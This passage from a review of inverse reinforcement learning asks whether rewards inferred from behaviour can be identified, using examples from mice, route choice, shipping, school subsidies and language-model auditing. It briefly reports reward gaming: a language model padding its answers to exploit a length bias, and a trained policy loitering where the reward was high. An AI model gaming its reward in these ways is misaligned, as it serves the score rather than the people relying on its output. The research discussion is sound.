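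The nearest equivalent of moving the coin is to separate qualities that went together in training. Longer answers tend to get higher scores, for instance, so a model may learn to write at length instead of writing well. *IR³* broke the inferred reward into components and found 22 that seemed to drive excessive length, through padding such as repetition and unnecessary caveats. When the researchers removed or penalised such components and retrained the model, its answers won 64 to 72 per cent of comparisons at equal length, against 50 per cent before. But finding the components required 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so someone had to identify the fault first.

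### Why predicting more of the same is weak evidence

When the true reward is unknown, researchers usually set aside some of the behaviour, infer a reward from the rest and test how well it predicts the part they set aside. This can expose a reward that fits badly or relies on coincidences in the data. But it can't distinguish between rewards that imply the same policy, because they predict the same behaviour while the environment stays the same.

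Three rewards fit the behaviour of the entropy-regularised mouse described earlier: its original reward, the shaped version that gives 8 for crossing to the pantry, and the logarithm of its policy. Suppose that the door out of the nest starts to jam nine times in ten, and that the rewards are given for each push, whether or not the door opens.

| How often the mouse in the nest pushes the door | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
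|---|---|---|---|
| While the door works | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| When it jams nine times in ten | 37% | 99.8% | 59% |

A million more choices with a working door would not help distinguish the three rewards, but about 50 choices with the door jammed would probably be enough to tell the first from the third. Under the third reward, the mouse has no need to plan, so the jam makes no difference and the predicted choices are the same as those from copying the old policy.

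*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* applies this distinction to travel. Testing a model on routes set aside from the same data shows only how well it predicts those travellers' choices on that network. To test whether it has recovered their preferences, researchers need an intervention or data generated from known preferences. The review finds little evidence of actual interventions or of transfer from one network to another.

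### Route choices and school attendance

Rawat and Rust report that the Google Maps model has 360 million parameters, more than three for every trip in its data. The model recommends better routes, but this does not establish which of the rewards that fit the trips the travellers actually have. A better test would be whether the model can predict travellers' detours when a road is closed.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested several reward inference methods on Arctic shipping in two ways, and the ranking of the methods differed substantially between the two tests. The first test judged the routes that each method's reward implied. The second trained a new policy on each reward and checked whether it could reach destinations left out of training. With one reward, the new policy at first reached 38.5 per cent of these destinations, but this fell to 17.5 per cent with further training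 as the policy learned to loiter wherever the reward was high.

The new policy reached 81 per cent of the destinations when trained on the most successful reward, which depended only on the state. It still reached 62 per cent when trained on a score taken from a method that only imitates behaviour. Reaching the destination therefore shows that a reward is useful for training, but is only weak evidence that the people who chose the original routes had that reward.

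Economists have carried out a more convincing test. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families whose children attended school, and randomly chose which villages would start first. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), inferred parents' preferences using only data from before the payments began. They could do this because children's wages varied, and a payment for attending school affects a family's decision in much the same way as a fall in the wage the child could earn.

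Their predictions of the programme's effects tracked the experiment's results. A model that only reproduced past attendance would have predicted no change, as the mouse's third reward did. The experiment still could not distinguish between rewards that are the same for money and schooling but differ in other ways. The Danish study of car taxes used the same reasoning to predict the effects of a reform, but testing those predictions would require an actual change in the taxes.

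### Mice in a maze

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analyzes recordings of mice, some of them thirsty, in a branching maze with 64 dead ends, one of which had a water spout. The method describes a mouse's reward as a mixture of several maps of the maze, and the mixture can change over time as the mouse drinks its fill or loses interest.

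For the thirsty mice, one of the inferred maps favoured the water spout. This is a useful check, since the experimenters had made water more valuable to these mice. But it is fairly easy to pass, because counting visits to the spout would probably have shown the same thing. A harder test would be to block a corridor and predict which way the mice would go round.

Since a reward that varies freely from step to step can't be identified, the method assumes that the mixture changes gradually. This is plausible for a mouse's thirst but less so for sudden fear.

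### Where the theorems hold up, and what nobody checked

These results agree with the theorems in several ways. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward in the environments where their condition held and failed where it didn't. The rewards that transferred best in Fu's experiments and in Arctic shipping depended only on the state, a restriction that can make a reward identifiable from a single environment. The studies of language models found rewards with similar accuracy but different scores, as expected from observing a single environment.

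Researchers examined the behavioural model much less closely. Recovering the rewards of Rolland's simulated agents confirms the mathematics but does not show that any trained network or person follows the model. Villin and colleagues do allow for an expert who is noisier or more consistent than the observer assumes, and prove that this mismatch adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum.

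For language models, the formula in *IR³* is exact only if training has reached the best possible trade-off, and real training usually stops earlier. The formula would still produce a reward, because it can turn any difference between two models into a reward, even a difference caused by a training fault. *The Alignment Auditor* fixes the amount of noise in advance and allows only rewards that are weighted sums of the model's internal features. It acknowledges that this is restrictive for complex behaviour.

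In studies of people, a prediction depends on the inferred preferences, what people believe and how they decide. Todd and Wolpin's success supports all three together. Had their predictions failed, the experiment alone would not have shown which part was wrong. Clairaut was in a similar position when he blamed the law of gravity for an error in his own calculation.
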